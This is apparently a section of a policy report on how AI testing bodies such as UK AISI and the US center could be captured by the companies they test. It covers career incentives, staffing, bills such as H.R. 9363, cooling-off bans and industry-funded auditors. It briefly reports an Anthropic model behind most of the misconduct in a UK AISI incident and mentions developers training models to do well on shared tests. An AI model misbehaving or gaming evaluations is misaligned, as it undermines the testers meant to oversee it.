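Testing bodies like UK AISI and the US center have few staff, test models from only a few companies, usually need those companies' consent, and cannot punish them. Each of these differences affects how well the older research predicts what AI testers will do.

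#### Skills that companies want

The human-capital hypothesis fits hands-on testers well. AI developers employ their own evaluators, so a government tester who finds a serious flaw shows a skill that the companies pay for. Developers also often want to hear about flaws privately, as OpenAI's quick fixes to ChatGPT Agent suggest.

Testers' incentives change when it is time to report the result, because a public finding may embarrass the company and a warning to ministers may delay a release. Testers who hope for a job at the company are therefore more likely to soften their reports than to search less hard for flaws.

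Both effects are probably stronger at AI safety institutes because more money is at stake. A patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 and might start at $160,000 as a patent attorney. Staff at UK AISI have turned down pay packages worth millions.

#### A handful of employers

The US center has agreements with only five developers, so a tester there can guess where the next job might be, which makes favouritism more likely. Patent examiners who couldn't be sure which firm would have an opening were lenient towards several. A tester might similarly go easier on all five, and comparing the developers' results with each other wouldn't reveal it.

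The strong market for AI researchers also makes favouritism more likely, if testers behave like the patent examiners, whose leniency more than doubled in years of strong job growth. Rivalry between developers reduces this risk, because each has reason to object if a competitor gets an easy test, but they can object only if they can see the results.

#### No power to punish

A tester can do less for a company than a regulator can. An SEC lawyer can reduce the damages a company pays, while a tester can only choose an easier test or describe a flaw more gently. This weakens the case for expecting capture. Regulatory schooling is also less likely, because testing bodies write voluntary guidance instead of binding rules.

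However, favours will become more valuable if governments start to act on test results. The center's tests seem to have had little effect on the Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models, but if test results decide the next such dispute, a lenient report could greatly benefit a company.

SEC lawyers and Moody's analysts could build a reputation through public work. But when a testing body doesn't publish its results, the company that owns the model may be the only outside employer that knows how good a tester is. That gives testers more reason to please that company instead of trying to impress other employers.

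#### Voluntary access

Law firms that want patents have to deal with the patent office, but AI developers can refuse to give testers their next model. Even testers who plan never to leave government therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which makes leniency more likely. Researchers usually look for leniency by comparing leavers with stayers, but they would find no difference if everyone at a testing body were equally lenient.

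The need for access doesn't always stop an institute from reporting findings that reflect badly on a company. UK AISI openly reported that an Anthropic model was behind most of the misconduct in its July incident.

#### Few staff and few tests

In a small team, one biased person affects a larger share of the work, and fewer colleagues know enough to notice. Small numbers also make bias very hard to measure. Suppose that testers who later joined companies had run half of the US center's first 40 evaluations. Suppose also that each evaluation ended in a pass or a fail, and that 63 per cent passed, the same share as for patent applications. By chance alone, the pass rates of these testers and their colleagues would differ by at least 12 percentage points about four times in ten. That gap is as large as the patent study's highest estimate of examiners' leniency towards future employers over the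 whole period. Comparing pass rates therefore could not show whether the center's testers had been guilty of favouritism.

#### Directors

The studies of lawyers, examiners and analysts are weak evidence about directors, whose work is harder to measure. Kelly negotiated agreements and managed people, so test scores would not show whether she was tough or lenient. Contacts and reputation are also a larger part of what a former director can offer an employer. The old finding about communications commissioners is more relevant and more worrying, though those commissioners, unlike institute directors, voted on rules that companies had to obey.

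#### Losing people

The Brazilian results are a better guide to the effects of losing testers than to the effects of changing directors. Brazilian towns replaced people at every level, while the US center kept testing with many of its methods intact when its directors changed. If a testing body lost much of its technical staff, the harm would probably be greater than in the schools, because trained teachers are far more common than people who can test a frontier model for biological dangers.

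The US center, whose purpose changed under Trump, is much like the agencies where Bolton and colleagues would expect senior staff to leave. Its technical staff may also be quicker to leave than the career officials they studied, because many testers have spent less time in government and have better offers elsewhere.

Lucca and colleagues found that 88 per cent of bank regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later. Regulators with advanced degrees left about two years sooner than others, and departures rose when the economy was strong. These findings point to short stays at AI testing bodies during an AI boom.

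The hope of promotion probably kept few managers at the US center during its long vacancies, because the Commerce Department chose outsiders both times it filled the director's post in 2026. UK AISI's managers have more reason to wait for promotion, since Nate Burnikell was promoted internally to one of its top jobs.

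## Proposals for keeping government AI testing stable and independent

No law establishes the US center, so a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. Members of both parties want to establish it in law. Other proposals would change how long testers must wait before joining a company, what they publish, or who employs them.

### Writing the center into law

*S. 3952*, a Senate bill by Young, Cantwell and colleagues (2026), would establish by law a center to develop voluntary standards for testing AI. A House bill, H.R. 9363 by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, has advanced further. The House Science Committee voted for it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

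| Proposal | What it would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3952 | Put the center in law and support voluntary testing standards | Introduced in February 2026 and sent to the Senate Commerce Committee |
| H.R. 9363 | Put the center in law, double its budget and let it pay some experts more | Approved by the House Science Committee in June; still needed votes in both chambers |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Put the center in law and license outside auditors for frontier developers | Discussion draft, June |
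| Cantwell's framework | Have NIST set standards, with continuous government and outside testing | Principles without bill text, October |

The third proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has the most far-reaching proposal on testing. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes an aide who said enforcement could include civil or criminal penalties.

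H.R. 9363 would keep the center inside NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the director would join any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. These powers might have helped Chris Fall during the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models.

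The best objection to H.R. 9363 is that it would protect the center's existence but not its work. The bill gives the center no regulatory power and would not stop a president from handing the most sensitive tests to the NSA, as Trump did. The center's legal basis would also expire after five years. But until then, only Congress could abolish the center, which should reassure people deciding whether to work there.

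### Protecting the director

H.R. 9363 sets no fixed term for the director and no limit on dismissal. It gives the commerce secretary three months to appoint the first director but no deadline for replacing one who leaves, so a later vacancy could last as long as the fourteen months after Elizabeth Kelly resigned.

A stronger law could, for example, give directors five-year terms and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect. If Collin Burns had formally taken office under such a law, the White House could not have removed him merely for having worked at Anthropic.

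A fixed term with protection from dismissal could leave a government stuck with a poor director, and officials could still ignore a director they can't dismiss. It also would not have kept Fall from resigning, and the order to stop publishing came while he was in the job. A deadline for filling vacancies, with a named deputy in charge until then, would be a smaller change and probably easier to pass.

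### Larger budgets and special pay

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for the center through 2032, twice its present budget. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, more than UK AISI's budget. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be higher than the amendments proposed. Even if the bill passes, Congress would have to provide the money separately each year.

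The bill also lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service pay scales and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too. Fifteen experts would help the center, but it would still be much smaller than UK AISI.

More money would not make the center more independent. Its staff cut back their public reports because officials told them to, and a director hoping for a bigger budget may be less willing to object.

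### A duty to publish results

Senator Budd's June letter asked the White House to let the center publish where possible. In September, a coalition of advocates urged Trump in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to release the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier models. Releasing it would at least let outsiders see what the testers and companies had agreed to do.

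H.R. 9363 would make publication optional and leave the decision to the director. This is better than leaving it to the White House, but the secretary could replace a director who published something unwelcome. The bill would also forbid the center from releasing information from a company without the company's consent. Staff could report freely on a Chinese model that anyone can download but might need the developer's permission to report on an unreleased American model, so the public would learn most about models that other researchers can already test.

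A firmer rule might require officials to publish a summary of every test within 90 days of a model's release, leaving out the details of attacks, and to notify the public whenever they withhold a summary. ABC News cites as a precedent the US car safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and publishes the data. But the agency can buy a car from a dealer, whereas AI testers need a developer's help to examine an unreleased model. If officials had to publish results, some companies could stop cooperating unless the law also required them to give testers access.

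### A longer wait before joining a company

Existing American law mostly restricts lobbying by former officials rather than the jobs they can take, and H.R. 9363 would not change that. The legal cooling-off period that Tom Darling proposed for British policymakers could also cover government AI testers.

A two-year ban on joining tested companies would give testers less reason to please those companies, and the testers' confidential knowledge of tests and rival models would be largely out of date by the time they arrived. The main drawback is that the ban would make recruitment harder.

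Suppose a senior evaluator can earn £145,000 a year at UK AISI, the top rate that The Star reported below the most senior level, or £500,000 a year at an AI company. The company salary, which comes to £2 million over four years, is a cautious estimate given the packages that some of the institute's staff have turned down. She wants to spend two years in government and then move to the company. If a ban prevents the move, she spends the next two years at a university or nonprofit that matches her government salary.

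| Her next four years | Total pay | Loss compared with joining the company now |
|---|---|---|
| Four years at the company | £2,000,000 | None |
| Two years at UK AISI, then two at the company | £1,290,000 | £710,000 |
| Two years at UK AISI, then two elsewhere because of the ban | £580,000 | £1,420,000 |

The ban doubles the amount of money a person gives up by working in government for two years, not counting tax or any rise in the value of company shares. Some people would still take the job, since UK AISI's staff already give up large sums, but the institute would probably lose candidates who planned to return to industry.

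For someone already at the institute, the ban would weaken the incentive to leave. Leaving for the company today would earn her £1,420,000 more over four years than staying, but the ban would halve that gain to £710,000 because she would have to spend the first two years elsewhere. A ban could therefore help the institute keep its current staff while making it harder to replace them. Ministers would have to apply it with little warning, or testers might leave before it took effect.

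The government could pay each departing employee the £710,000 they lose because of the ban. For ten people this would cost £7.1 million, about 11 per cent of the institute's annual budget. A one-year ban would halve that cost. Limiting the ban to companies whose models the employee had personally tested would help junior specialists, but senior evaluators have probably worked on models from every leading developer.

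### Borrowed researchers and company shares

Secondments, in which researchers work for the government temporarily and then return to their employers, could bring in expertise without asking anyone to give up a career. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, S. 3952 would regulate some of these arrangements by requiring certifications and audits to ensure that temporary fellows do not perform "inherently governmental functions", meaning decisions that only officials should make. For example, a fellow from OpenAI might help build a biology test but could not decide whether to warn ministers or agencies about a model that did well on it.

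The weakness of secondments is that fellows return to their companies knowing how the government tests models. Rules that limit what fellows can decide don't prevent this, so an agency would have to keep fellows away from secret tests or recruit them from universities and nonprofits instead. H.R. 9363 offers another source of testers by allowing exchanges with similar institutes in friendly countries. A tester from UK AISI could bring recent experience with frontier models to Washington without being on a developer's payroll.

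Shares need a separate rule, because someone can resign from a company and still profit from its success. The simplest rule would require everyone who tests models or approves results to sell any shares in AI developers before starting, including shares in a former employer's rivals. A strict version would put off researchers whose wealth is mostly in shares that are hard to sell or that they expect to rise in value, so an agency might let them start on research that affects no particular company while they still hold shares.

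### Methods that survive a departure

Better records would reduce the harm from turnover without restricting anyone's career. UK AISI's Inspect software already partly serves this purpose. Obernolte and Trahan propose that the US center catalogue the evaluation methods that companies and academics use, check whether those methods work, and produce resources to help other agencies run their own tests. The center would also coordinate with allies on shared test environments.

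These records would help a new tester repeat an old evaluation and compare the results. They would help less with elicitation, which testers must largely redo for each new model. A long handover, in which a departing tester works beside their successor on a real model, would preserve more of that skill.

If agencies share their tests, developers can train their models to do well on them, so agencies should share software and general methods but keep some questions secret. They should also put someone in charge of each secret test, or it may become useless when the person who wrote it leaves.

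### A standards body funded by industry

In July 2026 Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that much of the testing move to a new organisation. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Industry would provide most of the money so that the new organisation could afford leading researchers and enough computing for large tests.

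Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a U.S.-led global watchdog that would choose the benchmarks defining a frontier model and update its evaluations about every three months. Developers would at first volunteer models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Hassabis wants independent members to hold a majority on the board and hopes the body will be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

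Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and David Sacks praised the plan, according to Kahn (2026) in *A FINRA for AI?*. Kahn also cited a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the SEC.

A private body would address the problems of low government pay and small budgets. It could also be less exposed to a change of president, though the SEC's political leaders would still supervise it. But the companies it tested would provide most of its money, and its staff could still leave to work for them.

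FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn reports that a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms found that FINRA labelled no firm "restricted" in the first year it could use the label to warn investors, though the consultancy thought at least 13 brokerages deserved it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected to starting on a voluntary basis and asked for a clear path to mandatory rules, with independent audits of whether companies meet them.

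A compulsory fee, set by law for every frontier developer, would partly solve the funding problem because no company could punish the body for a harsh report by withholding money. The fee would not stop companies from offering its staff jobs, so the body would need its own cooling-off rule. It could pay staff well enough to make that rule easier to accept than it would be at UK AISI.

### Auditors hired by the companies

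The White House has since taken a quicker route through a voluntary accord, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed with Trump in September 2026. In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By the same date, each company must also form an internal safety team and announce how it will put technical safety controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

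Outside auditors could add staff to a field that badly needs them, and their work would continue if a government agency lost its director. They would also give testers who leave government an alternative to working for a developer. However, the company being audited would choose and pay the auditor, and perhaps decide whether to renew the contract.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and could benefit from stricter qualifications, but her example is persuasive. A company could hire the firm that helped design its safety controls, agree on a narrow set of questions and present a favourable answer as approval of the whole system.

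This arrangement shifts the revolving-door problem to auditors more than it solves it. An auditor may hope for a job at a client, as a government tester might, and also has to worry about losing the client's business. The credit-rating analysts whom Cornaggia and colleagues studied faced both pressures and favoured their future employers. The evaluator in the pay example could also get round a ban on joining tested companies by working for an auditor that one of them pays.

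Obernolte and Trahan's draft is stronger on this point because only licensed organisations could carry out its audits, and the center would analyse their reports. The licence could require auditors to disclose other business with a client, and require their staff to wait before going to work for that client. A public body could also assign auditors to companies and pay them from a common fund, so that auditors would not lose contracts for writing harsh reports. But the government would still need its own skilled staff to judge the quality of the audits.

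### What tested companies want from a tester

OpenAI has called for more support for the US center. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also favour outside testing of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

AI companies have practical reasons to support government testing. A capable tester finds flaws that a company's own staff missed, as the center did with ChatGPT Agent. A good result from a respected public body can reassure customers and help a company defend itself when officials threaten to restrict a model. Strong testing may also expose a careless rival. Large developers have a commercial reason to support compulsory testing, since they can absorb the cost more easily than small ones.

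A weak tester can also appeal to an AI company, because it is less likely to find a fault that delays a release and the company can describe a superficial test as government approval. But that approval loses its value once customers and officials notice how little the testers checked, so a company that expects to do well in testing should prefer a tester with a good reputation.

AI developers may be most comfortable with a tester that has skill but little power. H.R. 9363 comes close to creating one. The center would get more money and better-paid experts, but it would need a company's consent to publish the company's information, and no American government could use that information to regulate the related activity. OpenAI therefore risks little by supporting a larger budget. Its support for compulsory access or a duty to publish would be much stronger evidence that it wants a tester whose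 findings could embarrass it.
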